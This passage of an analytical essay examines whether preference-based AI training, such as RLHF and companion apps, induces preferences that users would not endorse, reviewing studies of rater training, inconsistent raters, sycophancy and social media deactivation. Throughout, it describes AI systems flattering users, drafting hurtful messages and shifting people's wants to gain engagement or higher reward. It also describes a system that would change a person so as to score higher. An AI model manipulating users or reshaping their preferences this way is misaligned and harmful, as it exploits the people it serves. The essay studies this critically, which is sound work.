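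Risky conversations also became more common in the collection between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but one possibility they mention is that different people had started leaving feedback. The increase therefore doesn't establish that flattering models were teaching people to want more flattery.

A change of that kind can look a lot like persuasion. Suppose the companion app has 100 users. Half prefer a reply that blames their friends and half prefer one that doesn't, so the reward gap is zero. If 25 of the users who dislike the blaming reply delete the app, the remaining users favour that reply by 50 to 25. The gap rises to ln(50/25) = 0.69, and training now pushes the app towards blaming people's friends, although nobody has changed their mind. The company would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, to find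 out whether the app is changing its users.

### Changed beliefs, changed actions and changed wants

An influence can also change what a person believes or does without changing what she wants. The woman might stop calling her friends because the app has convinced her that they are angry with her. If she would call them again on learning that they aren't, she still wants their company, and only her belief needs correcting. Or she might send a friend a cruel message that the app wrote for her and regret it the next morning.

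*Who's in Charge?* found real examples of both. In roughly 700 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%), users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Some had accepted conspiracy theories and acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In about 270 others (0.018%), users seemed to have acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives, and some regretted it immediately (the researchers' summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me").

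The researchers found no conversation in which a user had clearly come to make value judgements that weren't really their own. This is the category closest to an induced preference that the person would reject, so the result is mildly reassuring. But the study's criteria cover only users who notice the influence and say so in the same conversation, and someone who noticed a year later would probably not return to it to say so.

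The experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured beliefs, intentions and one behaviour, which was what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an approving one. The people who didn't apologise may have wanted to make up just as much as the others, but thought it was the other person's turn to say sorry.

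Their wish to use the chatbot again is closer to a preference, but it needn't reflect a new taste. A man who finds that a café serves good soup will want to go back, but the café hasn't changed what he likes to eat. Similarly, someone who discovers that a chatbot takes her side has learned something about the chatbot, and she may want to return because she has always liked support.

Persuasion experiments have similar limits. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is stronger evidence than a statement of intent because it costs the donor money. But a donor may have learned a fact about the charity, or given in to a good pitch, without caring more about the cause than before.

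Some changes in belief do last. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. The AI was arguing against a mistake, but bad arguments can probably have lasting effects too. The shifts in moral judgement that persisted for 14 days after short chatbot conversations are closer to a change in values, though judging an act wrong is different from wanting something else for oneself.

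Shi and colleagues directly measured people's willingness to choose an AI for personal conversations. Over 28 days, it rose mainly among participants assigned to discuss personal rather than impersonal topics. This is the best evidence here that talking to a chatbot can change whom people want to talk to. But the participants used ChatGPT every day, so the change may have depended on that habit and faded once they stopped.

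Everyone in that study also used ordinary ChatGPT, so comparing personal with impersonal topics shows that the topic makes a difference, but not that training on ratings makes a chatbot better at changing preferences. People might come to prefer any patient listener that is always available, however its developers trained it.

### A trial that could find out

The weakest part of the case is therefore the claim that training on feedback makes a system change what people want, and that the change lasts long enough to affect later ratings. None of these studies compares lasting preferences between people who used a system trained on its users' ratings and people who used the same system without that training.

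Independent researchers could test this with the cooperation of a company that makes a companion app. They would train two copies of the same version of the app. The first copy would learn from users' ratings at the end of each chat. The second would learn from outside raters, who would judge whether each reply suits a companion service. Each new user would then receive one of the copies at random and keep it for three months.

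Before and after the trial, the researchers would offer each person a real choice, such as a paid dinner with a friend or an app subscription of the same value. They would repeat the offer after a month in which nobody had the app, much as economists have paid people to deactivate their social media accounts. If users of the first copy still chose the subscription more often, training on ratings would have produced a preference that outlasted the habit. Their choices could still reflect a false belief, such as that friends no longer want to hear from them. To test this, the researchers could help half the participants find out whether their friends would like to meet, and see whether the preference persisted.

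Participants would also rate the same fixed set of replies before and after the three months. If users of the first copy came to favour its style more than users of the second did, the app would have changed the ratings that train its successor. None of the experiments with real people has tested this feedback loop. The researchers would have to track people who quit, or they might mistake departures for changes of mind.

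Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that after the month without the app, 30% of one group and 35% of the other choose the subscription. The researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the app changes only the most susceptible 2% of its users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the difference can't exceed two percentage points. Each group would then need about 8,400 people, even if the app changed every susceptible user. The trial could be smaller if the researchers measured loneliness and attachment at the start and recruited more of the people most likely to change, but these are also the people the trial could hurt most.

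Cheng and colleagues handled a milder version of this problem by choosing fairly minor conflicts and telling all participants afterwards what the experiment had done. Researchers could likewise begin with a harmless preference, such as whether people would rather spend a free hour on chess or crosswords. If an app trained on ratings could not shift even that preference, the worry about friendships would look weaker. It would not be groundless, because loneliness may make people easier to influence than boredom does.

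The result of the month without the app would also affect how a company should collect and use its data. If people's preferences return to what they were before, the company could collect ratings after a break and avoid much of the app's influence. If the changed preferences persist, waiting won't help, and the company will have to decide how much weight to give preferences that its own training produced.

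## Preferences produced by rater training and by the labelling task

A company can also influence preferences before it trains a model. Much of the data for RLHF comes from paid raters, whose recorded preferences are partly a product of the job. They typically read a guide to what counts as a good answer, practise on examples and then compare many pairs of answers. They often have to choose even when they have no opinion.

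### Teaching raters to fit the algorithm

When people don't choose the way a learning algorithm assumes, researchers normally change the assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change people's answers.

In the main task, a delivery van drives around a small grid. Each move subtracts one point (two on brick), a coin adds one, and the trip ends when the van reaches its destination, which adds 50, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50. Participants learned these values by driving the van. They then said which they preferred in each of a series of pairs of short trips, mostly three moves long. The algorithm had to infer the point values from these choices alone.

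To do that, it needs an assumption about how people turn values into choices. The usual one, *partial return*, is that people add up the points within each trip. An alternative, *regret*, is that they judge how far each move fell short of the best move available. Suppose trip A passes over three coins and scores 0, while trip B passes over none and loses 3 points. But reaching the destination from the end of A loses 5 more points than reaching it from the end of B. A is then better by 3 points under partial return, but B is better by 2 under regret. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a person with the same values would choose A 95% of the time if partial return is right and 12% of the time if regret is right. An algorithm that uses the wrong assumption will infer that person's values incorrectly.

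The team tried three interventions. The first displayed each trip's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. This intervention is only a proof of concept, because nobody knows the true reward outside an experiment. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which encourages judging by partial return, and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which encourages judging by regret.

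The team compared each intervention with a control group. They measured how well the intended assumption predicted people's choices, and how often a system that maximised the learned reward drove almost as well as possible when scored with the true points.

| Intervention | Intended assumption | Fit of the choices | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | Better | Mostly better |
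| | Regret | Better | Better |
| Training, then the same game | Partial return | Better | Worse |
| | Regret | Better | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | Better | Better |
| | Regret | No clear change | Better |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | Slightly better | Better |
| | Regret | No significant change | Better |

The last column is based on inspecting performance curves, not on a statistical test, and the groups in every intervention but the first had only 9 or 10 people each. The team concludes that all the training improved the learned reward, but training people towards partial return in the same game made it worse. The team attributes this to a known weakness of the partial-return assumption. As with Bob's scores, comparisons between equally long trips don't reveal where zero is. Training people to fit an algorithm's assumption about preferences can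 therefore worsen the reward it learns.

Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the team asked some participants "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that they would think about where the van ended up. The question shifted their choices significantly towards regret, which was not the assumption the team intended.

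In the main rewording experiment, the team excluded 33 of the 60 participants for failing checks of attention or understanding. That is reasonable in a study of how people apply rules they have understood, but it means the results come from people who are good at following the task, much like raters who have passed a company's entrance test.

### Whether only the expression changes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express preferences without seeking to change what people value. This is plausible for the reworded question. In their lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. Someone can consistently say both, so a company that switches from one question to the other collects a different judgement without changing her mind.

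However, the experiments can't show that people's values stayed the same. The researchers assigned the values, as points in a game, and did not measure whether participants wanted anything different afterwards. It is also easy to separate values from how people express them when participants don't care about the game's coins.

Suppose the guide for a companion app tells a rater to prefer warm chatbot replies and gives thirty examples. After a month she picks the warm reply immediately. She may have come to like warm replies, or she may be applying the guide while privately finding them cloying. Her votes would be the same in either case. We could learn more by asking her, a few weeks after the job ended, which reply she would want for herself, with no pay depending on the answer. If she then chose the plainer reply, the training had probably changed only how she voted.

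The new-game experiment shows that training can carry over to another task. Participants who had learned to add up points for the van also did so for a spaceship, in a game with different rewards. But this happened within one paid study, and participants carried over a method of comparison rather than a new thing to want.

Training can also change a preference by changing a belief, rather than a value or the way a value is expressed. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and one who expects it to wobble will prefer the long road, though both want to arrive quickly and safely. In their experiment, priming people about a system's abilities significantly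 changed their preferences.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally have an accurate idea of how well the system will perform after training, which is often imperfectly. Correcting a rater's belief, as the briefing on arithmetic did, therefore induces a preference that is more useful than her original one. But a company that exaggerated its car's abilities would get votes for the cliff road without changing anyone's values. A company may therefore spoil the data even if it alters only raters' beliefs or how they express their preferences.

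### When there is no preference to express

All this assumes that raters already have a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often don't, citing sixty years of research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. He concluded that many of them had no opinion but answered anyway.

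In a 1995 article on the construction of preference, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, because they don't have a complete ranking of everything they might have to choose between. For example, he and Sarah Lichtenstein had found in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the one they rejected, so no single ranking fits both answers. Typically they choose the gamble with a likely small prize but put a higher price on the one with an unlikely large prize, perhaps because a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize.

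A constructed preference can still be informative. If a rater chooses answer A in three out of four settings, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a company may reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. They distinguish constructed preferences from *non-attitudes*, where the rater has no view and answers because the task requires it, and from *measurement artifacts*, where she has misread the reply or misunderstood the scale. They call a preference *genuine* when it reflects her own values or tastes, even if it is not firm.

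They propose to tell these apart by checking for consistency. A company can show a rater the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or ask several questions that bear on the same value. Changed answers to repeated items suggest a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. The simplest check is to repeat items. Repeating 5% of them adds about 5% to the cost, but enough other items must come in between for raters to forget their first answers. If one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another consistently takes it to mean "comforting", none of these checks would reveal the difference.

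The team applied the idea to two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be seen as either balanced or evasive.

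The 44 cases don't show how common each type is, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. The team also sorted them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar remarks were classed as non-attitudes. But a rater might sensibly score a greeting lower when a better one appeared beside it. The overall rate of inconsistency is also uncertain. The paper reports 20% of similar pairs in the main analysis of PRISM and 55% in a check on a much larger set.

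In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. One of the researchers judged that three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. Ratings differed by more than 30 points 5% of the time for a pair about the education of bank executives and 24% of the time for the reactor pair, where most raters presumably didn't know what the technical terms meant.

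### What happens when a company removes inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, though both figures need careful interpretation.

The 13.2 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. The overall average is midway between the two, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points, and dropping only a few raters would probably change it less. The paper's detailed results don't explain the 18.6%. In simulated panels of five people, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Some verdicts would presumably change with any randomly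 chosen half, because some prompts are close calls, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning in this analysis, where the team measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to how much they varied across random prompts. Suppose one rater gives 10 to a question about how schools record grades and 90 to a request for pupils' home addresses, while another gives both 90. The first counts as less consistent, though she may have read more carefully. This might also explain why the less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings on average, since people who mark everything on an alarming theme as harmful will appear both strict and consistent.

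The evidence is therefore stronger that raters contradict themselves than that a company should remove those who do. The team says it remains an open question whether filtering improves a reward model. It also found that age, politics and other traits hardly predict inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid the problem by screening applicants for these traits.

The type of answer matters. Suppose, for example, that 100 raters compare a short answer A with a long answer B. Forty have a settled view, and 24 of those prefer A. The other 60 have no view but must choose.

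| What the 60 do | For A | For B | Reward gap | Expected to repeat their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 54 | 46 | 0.16 | 70% |
| Choose the longer answer two times in three | 44 | 56 | −0.24 | 73% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 24 | 76 | −1.15 | 100% |

Random choices weaken the signal, but a habit shared by raters can reverse it. The repetition test doesn't detect such a habit, because raters who always follow it give the same answer each time. Cutting B to half its length without changing its content would reveal the habit, but someone would try this only if they already suspected that length was the cause.

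Repeating questions can help a company find raters who have no preference, but it can't show whether a stable preference was induced. Rater training makes stable, induced preferences more likely because its purpose is to get people to apply the same rule every time. Whether that is a fault depends on why the company wants the raters' judgement.

### What the raters are there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the *extension* model, raters apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide. In the *evidence* model, they inform the developers about the world or about what the community thinks. In the *authority* model, they help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public, and the developers have reason to comply even if they disagree.

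**Extension.** Here the developer wants to induce the rater's judgement. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers, who wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences" when they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and favoured applicants whose labels agreed with their own. A rater who chooses concise answers only because the guide tells her to has done her job well, whether or not she endorses the preference. But the company would be wrong to advertise the result as what people prefer, because that would suggest the public shared responsibility for a decision the company had made itself.

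When raters are there to judge facts, training is legitimate if it makes them more accurate. Explaining the reactor terms would probably do that. Telling raters which request to call harmful would only give the company its own opinion back. It would also remove much of the benefit of having several raters, because raters who all follow the guide are only as reliable as the guide. If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time.

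Training is riskier when raters are meant to represent the public, because the public hasn't been trained. If the guide calls a guilt-inducing goodbye manipulative, the company can't find out how many people would have objected to it without being told. Teaching raters how to use the scale, or how to answer in a form the algorithm can interpret, does less harm, as long as it doesn't change their values. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is defensible on that basis. Preferences that raters form during the task are a problem here, since they may not match anything the public thinks outside it. An "I don't know" option would help, because most people may have no view.

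In practice, companies mix these roles. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which suits the evidence model. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with the raters in an online channel. Coyne thinks this diluted the raters' independent judgement, though perhaps unavoidably.

**Authority.** If raters are supposed to decide, training them towards the company's answer takes the decision away from them. Coyne argues that companies undermine raters' authority when they select them for agreement, calibrate them with worked examples or overrule them. Raters can still be informed before they decide, just as jurors hear evidence and a judge's explanation of the law. A company could give its raters a briefing, preferably written by people who disagree with each other, provided that it doesn't also tell them which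 answer to give.

Constructed preferences are much less of a problem under this model. We expect jurors to form their view during the trial, and would worry if they arrived with one. But removing inconsistent raters becomes harder to defend, because democracies don't take the vote away from people who contradict themselves. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters were more permissive, so excluding them would have favoured the stricter side. If raters have no view, the company should let them abstain instead of counting a forced choice as a vote.

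Few paid raters have this kind of authority. On Coyne's account, raters have it only if they are a random or representative group, and the company probably also has to agree to be bound by their decisions. A handful of contractors who have passed an agreement test can't be such a group.

Coyne recommends choosing the model of the rater's role separately for each kind of question. Developers may decide on the system's tone, people with relevant knowledge should judge medical doses, and a representative group should decide how the system handles political controversies. A single instruction to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves raters to guess which role they have. If one rater follows company policy, another her own conscience, and a third what she thinks her neighbours would say, the reward model averages answers to three different questions.

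The makers of the companion app may therefore train raters to reject the line about being lonely without the user, if they have decided that the app shouldn't say it. But they can't cite those votes as evidence that the public objects. To find out whether it does, they would have to ask people who haven't read the guide. If they want the public to decide, they need a representative panel and must accept its answer, even if the panel approves of the line.

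## Whether endorsed and induced preferences can be told apart

A company that wants to treat preferences according to what caused them, or whether people endorse them, first has to find this out. Its evidence is mostly a record of people's choices.

### Two explanations of the same evenings

Suppose the woman picks the companion app on 80% of the evenings when her friends are also free. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the app then has a reward advantage of ln(80/20) = 1.39. Perhaps she simply likes it that much better. Or perhaps she slightly prefers her friends, which puts the app at −0.50, but a notification at nine o'clock sets off a habit that adds 1.89. Since −0.50 + 1.89 = 1.39, both explanations fit her evenings equally well. They come apart only if the notification stops:

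| Explanation | Reward advantage of the app | Habit effect | App evenings with the notification | App evenings without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the app | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| She prefers her friends but has a habit | −0.50 | 1.89 | 80% | 38% |

Observing a thousand more evenings won't distinguish the two explanations if the notification arrives every evening. But the company could switch it off on ten evenings chosen at random. If her choices on different evenings are independent, the probability that she picks the app on at least seven of those ten is 88% under the first explanation and 4% under the second.

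Ordinary reward modelling has no term for habit, so it defaults to the first explanation and never runs this experiment. Carroll and colleagues mention that, because of the same default, an algorithm that assumes people choose well apart from random mistakes may reach the absurd conclusion that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Other explanations also fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce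 the same behaviour whatever the person wants. The woman's evenings are therefore consistent with her loving the app, hating it or being indifferent to it.

The paper's main result is that favouring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when endless hypotheses fit their data, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward function. By that measure, some ridiculous explanations are about as simple as any that fit. The woman might want nothing and have a planner that just outputs what she does, or she might want, at every moment, to do exactly what she does. Such explanations need little beyond a description of her behaviour, which any correct explanation has to contain in some form.

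A sensible explanation of a person's behavior also has to specify how strong her habits are, how far ahead she plans and how she is swayed by irrelevant things. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of those people would have to include that difference.

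For every sensible explanation of a person's actions, there is another of about the same length in which she wants the opposite and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. Opposite wants can produce the same action even without such a planner. In the paper's example, a poker player calls a bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could see how she reached her decision, we might be able to tell which she wanted, but only if we already knew what the steps in her reasoning stood for.

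The mirror-image result is firmer than the claim that sensible explanations are longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture and support with mostly qualitative arguments. Neither shows that we can't know what other people want. We judge what others want all day, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. One example might be that people who say they regret something usually did not want it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, plus plenty of data, will be enough to infer what people want.

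A designer who adds a habit term makes an assumption of this kind, which limits what the notification experiment can prove. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the woman would do in every situation, including on evenings when her phone stays silent. If she picks the app on 38% of those evenings, someone could still say that she loves being notified, just as many people enjoy answering letters but never write first. The experiment would rule out that she prefers the app whether or not it notifies her. To attribute her response to notifications to habit, we have to assume that answering them isn't part of what she wants.

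An appendix to the paper applies the idea to manipulation. Suppose someone behaves differently after a system manipulates her. She may have new wants and be pursuing them sensibly. She may instead have the same wants as before, with the system making her act against them. Or the system may have overridden her reasoning but by coincidence left her doing what she now wants. All three readings fit everything she does. Someone who counts her present preferences will favour the first reading, while someone who discounts manipulated preferences will favour the second.

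A designer who can't decide which wants are real might tell the system to treat the old ones as probably real and the new ones as possibly real. That can be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designer gives the old wants a 95% chance of being real, and that leaving the woman alone for a month scores 20 in either case. Changing her scores 15 if her old wants are real and 200 if the new ones are. Her expected score if changed is 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 200 = 24.25, so the system changes her. The danger isn't limited to these numbers, because the system can choose which new wants to give her, and it scores highest with wants that are easy to satisfy.

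### Why the influence has to vary at random

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions that preference data must meet to support causal claims. They treat the answers a rater sees like the treatment in a medical trial, and her choice like the outcome. Each possible treatment must sometimes occur, and which one she gets must not depend on anything about her that affects her choice.

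The notification fails the first condition because it comes every evening. The second condition fails when users write their own questions. In one of the paper's examples, doctors ask about obscure topics, receive answers full of jargon and rate them highly. A reward model trained on those ratings could predict that people in general like jargon. The same problem would arise if the woman silenced her phone herself. She might do so mainly when she already planned to go out, which would make the notification look far more powerful than it is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend adjusting for such differences between users and using targeted interventions, such as choosing the silent evenings at random.

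Their framework explains which features of an answer lead someone to choose it, but it isn't meant to explain how she came to care about those features. If months of using the app had given her a taste for flattery, a perfect experiment would show that flattery causes her to pick an answer, but the company still wouldn't know where the taste came from. To find out, someone has to vary her exposure to the app.

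### Paying people to leave social media

Economists have tested how people's demand for social media changes after time away from it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked about 2,700 American Facebook users for the lowest payment they would accept to leave the site for four weeks. Among those who would accept $102 or less, they randomly assigned some to leave before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left watched more television alone, but also saw more of friends and family and reported higher well-being. Several weeks after they were free to return, they used the Facebook app about 23% less than the control group. The payment they would need to stay away for another four weeks was also up to 14% lower.

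These results suggest that some of the earlier use depended on a habit that a month's absence weakened. But people may also have found evenings without Facebook nicer than they expected, and correcting a forecast is different from losing an induced taste. Most of the measured value remained after the break. We also can't tell from the figures whether anyone disapproved of wanting to use Facebook, since a person may use something less without ever having minded how much she liked it.

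The length of the break may matter too. In 2017 Roberto Mosquera and colleagues kept people off Facebook for a week, and afterwards they seemed to value it more than before. The researchers suggested that people had missed out on information or that Facebook might be addictive. The two experiments differed in several ways, so we can't be sure that the extra three weeks explain the opposite results. But a company that tested its users' preferences after one week away might be measuring a craving when it is strongest.

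A much larger trial during the 2020 election had about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users stay away from the platforms, some for six weeks and the rest for one. In results published in 2025, staying away improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move someone from the middle of the population past roughly two people in a hundred. This is relevant to anyone who favors an outside standard, but it is poor evidence about endorsement, because a person can fully approve of a preference that makes her a little sadder, as Derek did when he dreamed of being a poet.

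Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song came closer to measuring endorsement in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a study of about 2,000 smartphone users. They offered some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own future app use. This group's use of social media and similar apps fell by about 16%, though nobody paid them to set limits. Someone who restricts what she can do tomorrow is expressing a preference about her own later choices, which a record of use doesn't capture. People who set no limits are harder to interpret, because they may be content or may not have got round to it. Even someone who sets a limit may only want to use an app less, without wanting to lose her taste for it.

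### A platform that people use and would pay to be without

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported a different kind of conflict in 2023. They asked more than a thousand American college students about leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students stayed, the average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But on average, users would pay $28 to have nearly everyone at their university, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have them leave Instagram.

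The two answers are consistent, because a student may dislike TikTok, but less than she dislikes being the only one who hasn't seen the joke. A log of her choices would show hours of use and the high price she would want for stopping, and a designer might take that as strong approval of the app.

The experiment shows that many users don't endorse the situation in which they choose, but not that TikTok changed their tastes. A student who has always hated short videos could give both answers if she watches them only to keep up with her friends. Like Vasanti, she can't choose the option she ranks highest. The answers are also averages from students in one country, so a company can't use them to identify which of its users feel trapped. If the woman's friends all had companion apps and had stopped going out, she too might use hers every night and wish that nobody had one.

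### Four tests a company could run

Experiments like these suggest four practical ways to examine a preference. A company can remove the influence and see whether the preference lasts, or supply information the person lacked. It can also explain to her how the preference arose and ask what she thinks of it, or look up what she said before the influence began. The table applies these tests to four imagined people, two of whom appeared earlier.

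| Person and preference | Without the influence | With more information | Asked about its origin | Earlier statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man raised in a closed sect wants to obey its leader | Lasts through a year away | Lasts, since he learned replies to every objection | He is grateful | He has always said the same |
| A former drinker prefers to stay sober because of his weekly meetings | Fades if he stops going | Lasts | He is grateful | He used to tell everyone to leave him alone |
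| The choir singer loves Bach | Lasts | Lasts | She is glad | At nine she begged to leave the choir |
| The smoker wants a cigarette after lunch | Fades after some months | Lasts, since he has read the packet | He wishes he had never started | At fifteen he found smoking disgusting |

The sect member passes all four tests, and the former drinker fails two. A company that only counted passes would give more weight to the sect member's indoctrinated obedience than to the former drinker's sobriety.

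Taking a break from an influence can expose an induced preference only if the preference fades once the influence ends, which is why the choir singer and the sect member both pass this test. A break can also destroy something valuable. The former drinker's wish to stay sober needs the support of his meetings, but most of us would say the wish is his own and he should keep going. A month without the companion app would be a fair test only if the woman had something else to do in the evenings. Otherwise it would mostly measure how much she dislikes being alone at home.

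**Supplying information** works well when a preference rests on a mistake, such as the woman's false belief that her friends are angry with her. It works badly when the influence has also taught the person how to respond to information. The sect member's teachers told him what outsiders would say and why, so he takes each new fact as confirmation of their warning. The method fails in the opposite way for the smoker, who knows the facts and rejects his craving but still has it.

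Only the question about origins is meant to test endorsement directly, and it roughly amounts to asking the person whether Christman's condition is met. Answering it requires an accurate account of the origin, which the company and the person may both lack. People are also unreliable judges of themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. The regress problem returns too, because the sect member's gratitude comes from the upbringing he is supposed to be judging.

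**Consulting earlier statements** is the easiest test to run, because the company already has the woman's ranking from sign-up. But an old ranking can't show whether a change was for the better. The test would reject a taste that someone worked to acquire and miss any influence that began in early childhood. Earlier statements are more useful when, like the therapy client's request, they concern the change itself. Suppose the woman had written at sign-up, "If I start cancelling on my friends, remind me that I didn't want to." Even this request could be mistaken, since she would have written it before she knew what the app would do for her.

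The company will learn more from the pattern of results than from a total. The smoker's preference and the former drinker's both fade without the influence, but the smoker rejects the origin of his preference, which is a good reason to help him get away from cigarettes. The former drinker approves of the origin of his, which is a good reason to keep the meetings going. No pattern will show that the sect member's preference was induced, though. Repeating the questions won't help either, because someone who has been thoroughly taught an opinion can easily pass the consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for raters. We could compare him with a brother who left the sect, but we would need a standard that comes from neither of them to judge which brother is better off.

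### When the causes are fully known

Suppose a company overcame all these difficulties and knew exactly how every influence affected every user. In their example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, Carroll and colleagues likewise assume that the designer knows how each action will change Bob. They then give a second example with the same mathematical structure.

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she dislikes nudges as much as Bob disliked conspiracy videos before his conversion. A nudge energises her, and she then likes nudges as much as Bob likes the videos after his conversion. She wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

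Many people will think that the original Bob should decide in his case and the energised Diana in hers. A rule based only on who prefers what and which actions change whom must treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong. More research into causes would not help, because the designer already knows that the system produced both Bob's taste for conspiracies and Diana's taste for nudges.

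One could object that the mathematical description leaves out too much. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, exercise is usually good for people, and Diana presumably hired the trainer, so a designer could add these facts and let the system treat the cases differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could list everything relevant for a system as open-ended as a social media feed. Their doubt seems right. None of these additions, however, concerns what caused a preference. An idealiser will care that the theories are false, an objective-list theorist will care about Diana's health, and someone who respects earlier requests will care that she hired the trainer. A designer has to decide which of these considerations matters before deciding which facts to add.

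The example can also mislead us about which preference is induced. Diana's tired state counts as natural because the trainer didn't produce it. But she is tired partly because she has been scrolling, and the company behind the feed may have worked hard to keep her scrolling. If we drew the diagram for that company's system, the preferences she has when tired would be the induced ones.

In ordinary life, Diana might settle the matter when she is calm by telling the trainer to nudge her three times a week and otherwise leave her alone. Most people would find this sensible. It works because we already trust calm people who are planning ahead more than tired or excited ones, which is another normative assumption.

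### What it costs to show what one endorses

A company might prefer to let its users show which preferences they endorse. If the woman doesn't endorse her taste for flattery, she can refuse to respond when the app flatters her, and it will learn to stop. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how hard this is.

In the model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to engage with something, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The algorithm's objective is long sessions. It infers what sort of user it has from when they engage, and picks the next item accordingly. Some users get more out of the less tempting items. They can show this by turning the tempting ones down, but each time they do, they lose whatever they would have got from the item.

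Suppose an honest conversation with the app is worth 10 to the woman and a flattering one is worth 8, but the flattering one keeps her talking for 40 minutes instead of 20. Suppose also that most users like flattery, so the app offers it by default. Refusing it then pays off only if she looks far enough ahead. In Shirali's model, the number of interactions that she effectively takes into account must exceed

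(value of honest) / (value of honest − value of flattering) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

If flattery is worth 9 to her, the threshold rises to 10. The burden is therefore greatest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the one she prefers. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the flattery every time. The algorithm in the model uses only engagement, so it cannot distinguish this user from someone who loves being flattered.

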